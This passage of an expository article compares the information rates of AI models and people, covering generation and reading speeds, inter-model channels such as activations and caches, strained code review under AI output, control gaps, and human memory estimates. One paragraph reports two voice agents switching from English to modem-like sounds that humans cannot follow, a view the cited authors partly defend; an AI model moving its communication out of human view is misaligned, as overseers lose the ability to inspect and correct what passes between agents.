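| GPT-6 Astra, low | 50 | 200 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
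| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, no reasoning | 86 | 344 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 6,324 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The tokens-per-second figures in this table exclude the time before the first token reaches the user. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models wrote 200 to 376 bits per second, or 20 to 38 times the estimate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour. A speed of 100 tokens per second would be 400 bits per second, which is 40 times the human estimate and 100 times the 4 bits per second of an average typist.

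Celeris-1 was the fastest model listed, but Artificial Analysis gave it no intelligence score. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the third fastest at 428 tokens per second, scored only 14 on the company's intelligence index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Artificial Analysis listed no speed for Mistral Large 4. The nearest substitute is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also has 49 billion active parameters and wrote 81 to 86 tokens per second, depending on the setting. That is close to the 87 tokens per second calculated above for a batch of 100 users, but the match is partly luck, since DeepSeek's model has more total parameters and probably ran on different chips. Hashrate Index reports that cloud companies did not expect their first Rubin systems until the second half of 2026.

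Some of Alibaba's Qwen models have their number of active parameters in their names, so we can roughly check whether that number determines speed. In the same table, a Qwen model with 95 billion active parameters wrote 39 tokens per second, and one with 3 billion wrote 133 to 142. The smaller model was faster, as the formula predicts, but only about 3.5 times as fast, even though it has 32 times fewer active parameters. Batch sizes, the number of chips and delays between them evidently matter a great deal too.

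Measured speeds also change with the date and the method. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort at 54 tokens per second in September 2026, then at 67 on 4 November and 45 on 23 November, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The last drop does not show that the model slowed down, because the method changed. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company introduced a new definition of speed on 3 November that includes the wait for the first token. It also began using longer tasks with several steps and counting tokens as each provider does, instead of using one tokeniser for every model. The 4 November table evidently still used the old definition, since it shows Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort taking 5.3 seconds to write 500 tokens after the first arrived, which is 94 per second.

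### Measured reading speeds

Users cannot directly observe how fast a model reads, but they can roughly estimate it from the time to first token if the prompt is long and the model writes no reasoning. Epoch AI, a research institute, used this method in the second half of 2026. It sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made from Project Gutenberg books, and told each model to reply immediately with the word "OK". Each prompt had a new 16-digit number near the start, so that the system could not process the text after it by reusing results stored from an earlier request.

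Epoch fitted a curve to the times for each model. The curves give these results:

| Model | Seconds for 100,000 tokens | Seconds for 850,000 tokens | Average tokens per second for the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 | 11.2 | 76,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 74,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 | 18.0 | 47,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 20.2 | 42,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 | 27.3 | 31,000 |

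An average adult reads about 5 tokens per second and would need 47 hours to read the longer prompt. The models read about 125,000 to 305,000 bits per second, which is 6,000 to 15,000 times as fast as the person's rate of about 20 bits per second. GPT-6 Astra read roughly 500 times as fast as it wrote.

The times include sending the prompt over the internet and waiting for a free machine. These fixed delays make up a larger share of the total for short prompts. On Epoch's curve for GPT-5.6 Terra, they account for about half of the 1.3 seconds at 100,000 tokens and about 6 per cent of the time at 850,000.

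Very long prompts are also slower because, in the standard design, a model compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a prompt therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens took 0.14 seconds when the prompt already had 100,000 and 0.32 seconds when it had a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the extra time stayed at about 0.13 seconds. Epoch infers that Anthropic uses a design that needs fewer comparisons. The results for Claude Opus 5 were also consistent with a constant extra time, but they varied too much to rule out an increase.

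A model can reply "OK" without understanding anything in the prompt, so Epoch measured how fast models process text, not how much of it they can use. The human figure of 20 bits per second comes from people reading for comprehension. The models' 6,000- to 15,000-fold advantage is therefore best treated as an upper estimate, because it compares processing speed alone with the speed of reading and understanding.

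### Images, audio and video

Models that accept images usually convert each image into tokens and process these in prefill along with the text. A model's image-reading speed therefore depends on how many tokens it uses for each image. If an image takes 1,000 tokens and the model reads 50,000 tokens per second, it can read 50 images per second. Audio and video work similarly, and longer recordings take more tokens.

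Published speed tests mostly cover text, and Artificial Analysis dropped its image test when it changed its method on 3 November 2026. For video, suppose a system takes one frame from each second and turns it into 250 tokens. An hour of video would be 900,000 tokens, which the system could read in 18 seconds at 50,000 tokens per second. It would process the video 200 times as fast as someone watching at normal speed, but it would miss anything that happened between the sampled frames. Using 25 frames per second would raise the total to 22.5 million tokens, far too many for a context window of 1 million.

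These speeds are harder to convert into bits than speeds for text, because the figure of 4 bits per token does not apply to a token that represents a patch of sky or part of a face. Until someone measures how predictable such tokens are, it is safer to compare how long a model and a person take to do the same task, such as finding a particular scene in a film.

### Errors that exaggerate a model's speed

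The most serious error in measuring current models is ignoring the wait before the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort wrote 376 bits per second once it had started, but it took 632.6 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer. Over the whole time, it averaged about 3 bits per second, slightly less than an average typist. At low effort, it averaged 115 bits per second. A typist given the same task would not necessarily have finished first, because volunteers in typing studies copy a text they can see, while the model had to work out what to write. A fair comparison either sets the model's speed once it starts writing against a person's typing speed, or times both from the question to the finished answer.

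Someone who wants to know how soon a job will be done needs the second kind of measurement. On 23 November, GPT-6 Astra's speed was 49 tokens per second at low effort and 45 at maximum effort, by Artificial Analysis' new definition. But the company estimated that an average task from its intelligence index took 3.1 minutes at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum effort, because the model wrote many more tokens at maximum effort. By then, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed minutes per task instead of tokens per second.

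The new definition counts those additional tokens as output, although most of them are reasoning that the user may never see. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took about 200 seconds to reach the first token of its answer, which at 45 tokens per second means about 9,000 tokens of reasoning. A 500-token answer would be about 5 per cent of what the model wrote. The figure of 10 bits per second for a typist excludes thoughts that aren't typed, so a comparison with it should exclude hidden reasoning too.

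Quoting a whole system's output as if it were one stream causes larger errors. In the example with four Rubin chips, the total for 100 users was 8,700 tokens per second, but no user received more than 87. Artificial Analysis reports the two rates separately in its hardware tests, as system output throughput and output speed per query. NVIDIA's data sheet gives total output in millions of tokens per second per megawatt, which only a very large number of simultaneous streams could produce. Such totals are useful for comparing a data centre with a workforce, as long as the human figure also covers the whole workforce.

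File sizes overstate the information in English text about eightfold, and they are far more misleading for images. If a model reads a 3-megabyte photograph in a fiftieth of a second, dividing the file size by the time gives an apparent rate of 1.2 billion bits per second. That is similar to the raw capacity of the cones in one eye, and comparing it with the 10 bits per second of human behaviour would be meaningless.

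Even an estimate of 4 bits per token is too high when the reader already knows most of the text. Suppose a model changes one token in a 10,000-token file by writing out the whole file again. At 100 tokens per second, this takes 100 seconds and would count as 40,000 bits. But a reader who has the original learns only the position of the change, which is about 13 bits, and which of 131,072 possible tokens is now there, which is at most 17 bits. The total is at most about 30 bits in 100 seconds, or 0.3 bits per second. The same correction has to apply to a person who retypes the file, since they would convey just as little.

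Speculative decoding makes this error more likely because the small model's guesses are most accurate when the text is predictable. Artificial Analysis uses varied prompts partly for this reason. A model that writes ordinary prose at 100 tokens per second, or 400 bits per second, might write a standard contract at 300 tokens per second. Each token of the contract carries perhaps 1 bit for a lawyer who knows the form, so the lawyer would receive only 300 bits per second.

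## Exchange between copies of a model and between models and people

A model that writes 400 bits per second produces text about 20 times as fast as an adult can read it. Another copy of the model can keep up because it reads tens of thousands of tokens per second. Copies can also exchange information in forms that people cannot read, such as key-value caches and changes to parameters.

### What copies can send each other

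| Channel | What one copy sends | Bits | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A 500-token message | 2,000 | Routine |
| Shared file | A 125,000-token book | 500,000 | Routine |
| Activations | One layer's results for 500 tokens | 64 million | Experiments |
| Key-value cache | Keys and values for 500 tokens | 400 million | Routine for the same model, experimental between different ones |
| Parameter update | A change to every parameter of Mistral Large 4 | 16.8 trillion | Training |

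The first two rows count information at 4 bits per token, and the others count raw data, so their ratios are a poor measure of how much the receiver learns. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The table assumes 8,000 activations per token, at 16 bits each, and 100 kilobytes of cache per token. At that size, the 10 GB cache in the earlier example would correspond to a 100,000-token document.

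Writing is the slow step when models exchange text. GPT-6 Astra read roughly 500 times as fast as it wrote, so one instance could process the output of about 500 others, but at 31,000 tokens per second it would fill a context window of 1 million tokens in about half a minute. Shared files help with this because one instance can write a file once and any number of others can read only the parts they need.

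Another advantage of text is that people can check it. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, talking in English, each confirmed that the other was an AI and switched to modem-like sounds that people could not follow. They consider the switch reasonable because spoken language suits the pace of human listeners, a limit machines don't have. The drawback they see is the loss of auditability, since people can no longer inspect what passed between the agents. If the sounds merely encode text, software can turn them back into words, but activations and caches are much harder to interpret.

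### Passing activations and caches

Researchers want to pass activations directly because writing discards most of what a model has computed. In the example above, a layer produces 128,000 bits of activations for a token, while 17 bits are enough to identify the token the model writes. Some of the discarded data, such as which other answers the model nearly gave, may be useful to another model.

Ramesh and Li tested this in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025). They paused one model partway through its layers, combined its activations with a second model's, and let the first model continue. This improved results by up to 27 per cent over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues instead trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model could use. On multiple-choice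 tests, the pair did about 3 to 5 per cent better than when the first model wrote out its analysis, and answered about twice as fast because the first model wrote nothing. The gains in accuracy are modest, and each new pair of models needs its own converter.

Two copies of the same model can exchange caches without a converter. The receiver gains no information from a cache, since anyone with the text and the parameters can recompute it, but it saves the time for prefill. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 80 billion bits, which a network link of 400 gigabits per second carries in 0.2 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra took 3.6 seconds to process a prompt of that length. Providers already reuse caches in this way, which is why Mistral can offer its discount on previously processed input.

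### Hinton's argument about shared weights

The largest transfers in the table are parameter updates, which are the basis of a well-known argument that machines learn faster than people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues that people pass on knowledge slowly because each brain is physically different. Nobody can copy one person's connections into another's head, so the learner has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers, however, can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what all of them studied. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

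CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. The figure for people, about 100 bits per sentence, comes second-hand from *Hinton*, a viewer's notes on one of his lectures.

Both numbers are reasonable as orders of magnitude. A sentence of 20 words carries about 100 bits and takes about 8 seconds to say at conversational speed. A full update to Mistral Large 4, at 16 bits per parameter, takes 16.8 trillion bits. Even with Hinton's lower figure, one exchange between copies carries 10 billion times as many bits as a sentence.

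But the ratio compares raw data with information. A copy that studies a million tokens of new text can learn at most about 4 million bits, yet its update is about 4 million times that size. Sending the other copies the text would take far fewer bits.

The update saves each copy the work of studying what the others processed. Suppose a thousand copies each process a different million tokens. After averaging, every copy has changed in response to a billion tokens but has processed only a million. A thousand people who each read a different book can't combine what they learned this way. To learn what was in the other 999 books, each person has to read them or listen to someone explain them. This is the stronger version of Hinton's argument, and it doesn't depend on the trillion bits.

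Copies of a model share what they learn through their weights mainly during training. If a thousand deployed copies do different jobs, their weights don't change. A copy that finds a better way to do its job can share it with the others by writing a message or a file, much as a person would. The improvement reaches the weights only if a developer later trains the model on records of that work.

Averaging also requires copies with the same architecture that started from the same weights. Otherwise the millionth parameter may have different functions in two models, and the average may serve neither. A plain average of a thousand copies also shrinks a change learned by only one of them to a thousandth of its size, so the averaged model may need many repetitions to learn a rare fact. A sentence can convey such a fact at once to any model or person who knows the language.

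### Training with little communication

Copies of a model in training normally share their changes after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds and each copy sends 16.8 trillion bits, each copy needs a connection that carries about 1.7 trillion bits per second. To get connections this fast, developers keep the chips close together, usually in one data centre.

Douillard and colleagues showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that copies can share updates much less often. Each group of chips trains its own copy for hundreds of steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The groups combine these changes, update the shared model and continue training from the result. With eight groups, the method worked as well as sharing after every step and needed 500 times less communication. In the example above, it would reduce the required rate to 3.4 billion bits per second.

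A 2025 successor, *Streaming DiLoCo*, spreads the traffic out by sending one part of the model at a time while training continues, and it uses fewer bits for each number. At 4 bits instead of 16, the example needs about 0.8 billion bits per second, which an ordinary fibre connection can carry. The resulting models were about as good as those from the earlier method. The tests used models with billions of parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works for a model with a trillion.

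These results also support the view that the copies do not need most of the data in an update, since sending hundreds of times less data did not make the models much worse.

### Lawrence's ratio of computation to communication

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, compares people and machines by their "embodiment factor", which is how much each can compute divided by how much it can communicate. Computers exchange gigabits per second and can share their results about as fast as they produce them, whereas people exchange only a few bits per second and so never communicate most of their conclusions.

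The brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though this is a rough guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. At 10 bits per second of behaviour, that is 10¹⁴ operations for every bit a person communicates. A Rubin chip running at its maximum of 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, with a 400-gigabit link, performs about 44,000 operations for each bit the link can carry. On these estimates, the human ratio of operations to bits communicated is about 2 billion times as high.

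The gap is much smaller for a model that communicates in text. Mistral Large 4 performs 98 billion operations to write a token, or about 25 billion per bit at 4 bits per token. The human ratio is about 4,000 times as high. Agents that exchange written messages have a limit similar to the human one, but less severe.

Lawrence believes that the narrow channel of human communication shaped human intelligence. Because people cannot transmit their thoughts in full, they have to work out what others know and want before they can plan together. He thinks individual intelligence evolved largely from this need to model other people and oneself, and that emotional intelligence may be one result. He concludes that a machine without the same limit might never reproduce some human abilities, which would make it hard for any machine to surpass people at everything.

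His conclusion about machines doesn't follow from his account of how intelligence evolved, though that account is plausible. An ability that evolved because of a limit may be learnable without that limit. Language models learn from text that people wrote for readers whose minds they had to imagine, so training can teach a model to predict what a reader knows or feels, even though the model never faced the pressure that produced this skill in people.

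### How much of a model's output people can read

When the receiver is a person, reading speed sets the limit. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 4,500 words a minute. Keeping up with one instance would take 19 people reading 238 words a minute without a break. If the model ran day and night and each person read for six hours a day, it would take 76 people.

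Hidden reasoning changes this result. In the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the answer made up about 5 per cent of what the model wrote. At that share, a model writing 100 tokens per second produces only 5 tokens of answer per second, which one person can just about read. She would see none of the reasoning behind the answer.

Keeping up is harder when the reader has to decide whether the output is right. Someone reviewing a code change has to understand the surrounding code and think about how the change might fail, and often runs it too. Software development therefore provides some of the best evidence of what happens when machines produce more than people can attend to.

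### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

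The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

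Output grew much more slowly than use of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Much of what a coding model reads and writes never becomes a finished change, so tokens are a poor measure of work done.

Because the number of developers also grew, the company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

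| Code review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose roughly 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

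The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also studied one company in unusually favourable conditions. The evidence that review became the constraint is strong, but it is too early to tell how much the lost review matters.

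The evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. These contributors' rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

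*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though reviewers would normally be expected to check changes more closely when they come from people who know the code less well.

### Summaries, samples and automated checks

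A reader who can't keep up with 4,500 words a minute can ask for a summary, which has to be about a nineteenth of the original length to match one person's reading speed. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Summaries work well when the important points are also prominent, but they can miss a detail such as a single line that switches off a password check in a 2,000-line change to a login page. Someone who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission. If the model that wrote the code also writes the summary, it may leave out a mistake that it failed to detect.

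Sampling avoids this problem, since the reader sees the original text. A reviewer who checks one change in 19 at random can estimate how often a common fault occurs, but she will probably miss a rare one. If ten of a thousand changes contain a serious fault, and she always recognises it, she has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one change contains it, her chance is about 5 per cent. She can improve the odds by choosing the riskiest changes instead of a random set, but she can then no longer use her results to estimate the overall error rate. A quarter of the developers in the survey used AI to decide which changes deserved attention, which makes the results depend on how well the AI judges risk.

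Automated checks can examine everything at machine speed. The simplest are tests that run a program and compare its result with the expected one. They catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. An AI reviewer can find faults that nobody specified, but it may make the same mistakes as the author if both are built on the same model. Automated reviewers also give people more to read. In the survey, 89 per cent of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

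### Gaps between machine speed and human control

Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), treats reviewing as part of a wider problem of control. He describes two gaps that appear as computers get faster. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a process and its controller. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between computation and the human world, which makes it hard for people to decide what goals the computers should pursue.

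A cybernetic gap can make control fail abruptly. If someone steering a boat reacts too late, they correct for an error that has already changed, and the boat swings from side to side. Extra speed makes little difference to a controller that is already fast enough, but one that falls too far behind can become "worse than useless". The same may be true of a reviewer who approves changes after later work has been built on them. By the time she finds a fault, undoing the faulty change may break the later work.

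Ethical gaps have more to do with deliberation. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call between leaders. A missile flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes about five minutes. Faster computers could detect a launch sooner, but people would still need time to decide what would justify a response.

Sandberg also points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal mainly with each other rather than with people. Sandberg wrote before coding agents arrived, but the company in the study by He and colleagues did much the same when it routed pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

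Stock exchanges have tried to close the gap with circuit-breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg warns that a circuit-breaker stops only the events its designers described in advance and can create a false sense of security about the rest. A rule based on prices and trading volume might miss a change in how different shares move together, even if that change is the first sign of a crisis.

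Governments and companies can also slow the machines down. Sandberg cites compulsory delays on stock markets, which remove the advantage of trading a few thousandths of a second before everyone else. A software company could similarly limit how many changes its agents submit. However, if the company in the study had kept each reviewer's load at its early-2025 level, its pull requests could have grown only as fast as its pool of reviewers, to 1.5 times the earlier number instead of 3.1 times.

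## Estimating how much a person remembers

People forget most of what they read, hear and see, so reading speed is a poor guide to how much they remember. Estimates of human long-term memory range from about a billion bits to 500 trillion bits. The lowest estimates come from testing what people retain, and the highest from counting the connections between brain cells.

### Landauer's estimate

Bostrom's figure of a billion bits comes from a 1986 paper by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many questions were true/false or multiple choice, which can detect a memory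 too vague to put into words. Often a second group took the same test without having seen or heard the material, so Landauer could subtract the correct answers people would have guessed anyway.

Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, gives the numbers for a reading experiment. People who had never seen a passage guessed 48 per cent of its missing words, and people who had read it guessed 63 per cent. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount remembered per word. At the readers' speed, this came to 1.2 bits per second. Picture tests gave 2.3 bits per second, and he settled on 2 as typical. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that makes

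2 bits/s × 57,600 s/day × 25,550 days ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ bits

To allow for forgetting, Landauer estimated that people lose about a billionth of what they remember each second, or 3 per cent a year. He admitted that this number was crude. If r is the rate of learning, λ the rate of loss and T the time elapsed, the amount remembered is

M = (r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

Two bits per waking second averages 1.33 bits per second over day and night. With a forgetting rate λ of one billionth per second, the amount remembered, M, is about 1.2 billion bits after 70 years. Landauer's final estimate was about a billion bits.

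Some later papers attribute a much larger estimate to Landauer. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (Knight, 2025) gives his estimate as 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, at least 10,000 times the roughly 10⁹ bits that Merkle and Smith report. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) also gives his result as about 10⁹ bits. The larger numbers may come from confusing his estimate with synapse counts, which are often in that range.

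Smith found a flaw in the step from test scores to bits. Comparing 63 with 48 per cent would be valid if every missing word were equally hard to guess, but some words are obvious and others nearly impossible. If reading the passage turned 15 words in every 100 from one-in-64 guesses into certainties, each of those words would account for 6 bits. That averages 0.9 bits per word over the whole passage, more than twice Landauer's figure. Smith's own correction raises lifetime memory to about 10 billion bits, but it relies on rough scaling from other experiments on the predictability of English. Merkle considers the original estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, a range that includes Smith's figure.

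The estimate also omits skills such as riding a bicycle, since Landauer did not measure how fast people learn them. When another researcher, Hunter, criticised the work in 1988, Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*.

### Forgetting and reconstruction

People forget new material quickly and lose what survives much more slowly, so assuming a steady loss of 3 per cent a year is too simple. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 people who had taken a course in cognitive psychology up to a decade earlier. Their knowledge declined for three years and then levelled off. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, gives the scores for recognising names and concepts from the course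 as 80 per cent after three months and 65 per cent after three years.

Guessing alone would have given a score of 50 per cent on this test. If the former students guessed whenever they did not know, they knew 60 per cent of the answers at three months and 30 per cent at three years. They therefore lost half of their knowledge in under three years. At Landauer's rate, they would have lost about 8 per cent. The effect on his total is small, however. If people lost half of everything within three years and kept the rest for life, his estimate would fall from 2.9 billion bits to 1.5 billion. Further losses between the end of his experiments and the three-month mark would lower the estimate somewhat more.

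How much someone seems to have forgotten also depends on the test. A person who cannot name the capital of Mongolia may still pick it from a list of four cities. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, unfamiliar objects that people found hard to recall consciously still influenced their answers in a recognition test about three weeks later. Comparing a person with a language model therefore requires asking both the same kind of question, because multiple choice makes either seem to know more than an open question would.

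People also fill gaps in memory with plausible guesses, often without noticing. Someone describing a restaurant she visited ten years ago may mention white tablecloths because restaurants of that kind usually have them. Even if she is right, her answer isn't evidence that she remembered them. In Landauer's reading experiment, readers supplied 63 words in 100 correctly, but people who had never seen the passage would have supplied 48. Counting all 63 as remembered would give about four times the amount that readers retained from the passage.

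### Recognising thousands of pictures

Picture experiments seem at first to contradict an estimate as low as 2 bits per second. In an experiment Lionel Standing published in 1973, people looked at 10,000 pictures and later chose which of two pictures they had seen before. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* reports that they were right 83 per cent of the time. After the same correction for guessing, they recognised about 6,600 of the pictures.

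Standing's pairs were easy to tell apart, so people may have needed only a short description of each picture. Someone who remembers only "bicycle" can pick a photograph of a bicycle over one of a lighthouse. Brady, Konkle and colleagues therefore made some of the choices harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). They showed people 2,500 objects over 5.5 hours and then tested them with three kinds of pair.

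| The new picture showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92% |
| Another object of the same kind | 88% |
| The same object in a different state or pose | 87% |

People had evidently remembered a good deal of detail. According to the magazine The Psychologist, the researchers said they had raised only the lower bound on visual memory.

To convert such scores into bits, Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's, which *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains. The model assigns each picture a random code of b bits, and the person remembers the codes. At the test, she chooses the picture whose code she remembers. She can go wrong only if the new picture happens to share a code with one of the N pictures she has seen, in which case she has to guess. The error rate is therefore about

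½ × (1 − e^(−N/2ᵇ))

Brady and colleagues calculated that people needed 13.8 bits per picture to match the 8 per cent error rate in the easiest test. That allows about 14,300 different codes. With 2,500 pictures in memory, a new one has a 16 per cent chance of matching an old code, and half of those matches lead to a wrong answer.

At 13.8 bits each, 2,500 pictures take up 34,500 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. A single 3-megabyte photograph file is about 700 times larger. The file is so much larger because it has to contain enough information to redraw the picture, whereas a person taking the test sees the picture and only has to say whether it is familiar.

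The 34,500 bits over 5.5 hours come to 1.7 bits per second, close to Landauer's 2, but this only weakly supports his estimate because the calculation uses his model. The model also ignores how similar two pictures are, so it gives 13.2 bits per picture for the 88 per cent score, fewer than for the easiest test, even though telling two similar mugs apart requires remembering more about them. The answers also don't prove that people stored a separate code for every picture. A checklist with a box for each of the 14,300 codes would work equally well and take fewer than 6 bits per picture. The experiments are good evidence that people remember thousands of pictures in some detail, but they leave the number of bits uncertain.

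### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an adult knows about English. They defined the information learned as the entropy before learning minus the entropy afterwards, and added this up across five kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | How they calculated it | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
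| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Choosing the right structure for 111 varied sentences | 697 |

The total for learning a language is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. An 18-year-old who had learned this much would have gained about 1,900 bits a day since birth. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person gains about 115,000 bits in a 16-hour day, so learning a language would account for less than 2 per cent of that.

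Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the total and are the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi imagined a space in which words with similar meanings lie close together. Before learning a word, a child has no idea where in the space its meaning lies, and learning it narrows the possibilities to a small region. To estimate how much information this takes, Mollica and Piantadosi used WordNet, a database of how English words relate to each other, to compare the distance between close neighbours with the distance between unrelated words. They estimated that learning a word takes 0.5 to 2 bits in each dimension of the space. Earlier research put the number of dimensions between 100 and 500, so 40,000 words could take from 2 million to 40 million bits.

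Mollica and Piantadosi also tried a method that doesn't need such a space. If children were born with 40,000 concepts and only had to match each one to a word, there would be 40,000! possible pairings. Specifying the right one takes about 554,000 bits, which they used as their lower bound for meanings. Their overall estimate ranges from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

The commentary *How much information is in a language?* praises the idea of the study but finds its assumptions unconvincing. The estimate also omits much of what speakers know, including which words usually occur together, how people take turns in conversation and what different accents sound like. It is best treated as a rough figure for vocabulary and not compared with everything a model has learned.

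### Counting synapses

Estimates of the brain's raw capacity start from synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Most neuroscientists think learning changes the strength of synapses. If so, each synapse can hold as many bits as it takes to specify its strength. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes.

The 5 bits come from a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. Larger synapses are generally stronger, so the researchers used size as a measure of strength. They looked for pairs of neurons that formed two synapses close together. Both synapses had carried the same signals, so any difference in their size was probably random. These differences were small enough for about 26 distinguishable sizes to fit between the smallest synapses and the largest, and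 log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

A different number of bits per synapse would not change the total much. At 2 bits per synapse, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The number of synapses adds more uncertainty, since Merkle cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Knight's figures of 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron give 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, six times the number that Zheng and Meister use.

The result is an upper bound because it assumes that every synapse can take any strength independently of the others. Most such combinations would not produce a working brain. Synapses also have to control breathing, movement and vision, which limits how many facts they can store. And the brain may use many synapses to store one bit, as a computer might keep several copies of an important file.

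Lasting memories may not be stored in synapses at all. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) collects evidence against the standard view that they are. Most spines in the hippocampus (the small bumps on neurons that receive signals at synapses) are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that neurons may store memories through the way they control their genes, which he acknowledges is speculative. If he is right, the number of synapses sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a person can remember. But turnover alone does not refute the standard view, because a structure can outlast its parts. Francis Crick proposed that molecules at a synapse could pass their state on to their replacements,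 and biologists have since found several that do.

### A lifetime of intake

Zheng and Meister obtain a much lower limit by asking how much information could enter the brain in the first place. If a person took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years and forgot nothing, the total would be

10 bits/s × 3.16 × 10⁷ s/year × 100 years ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits

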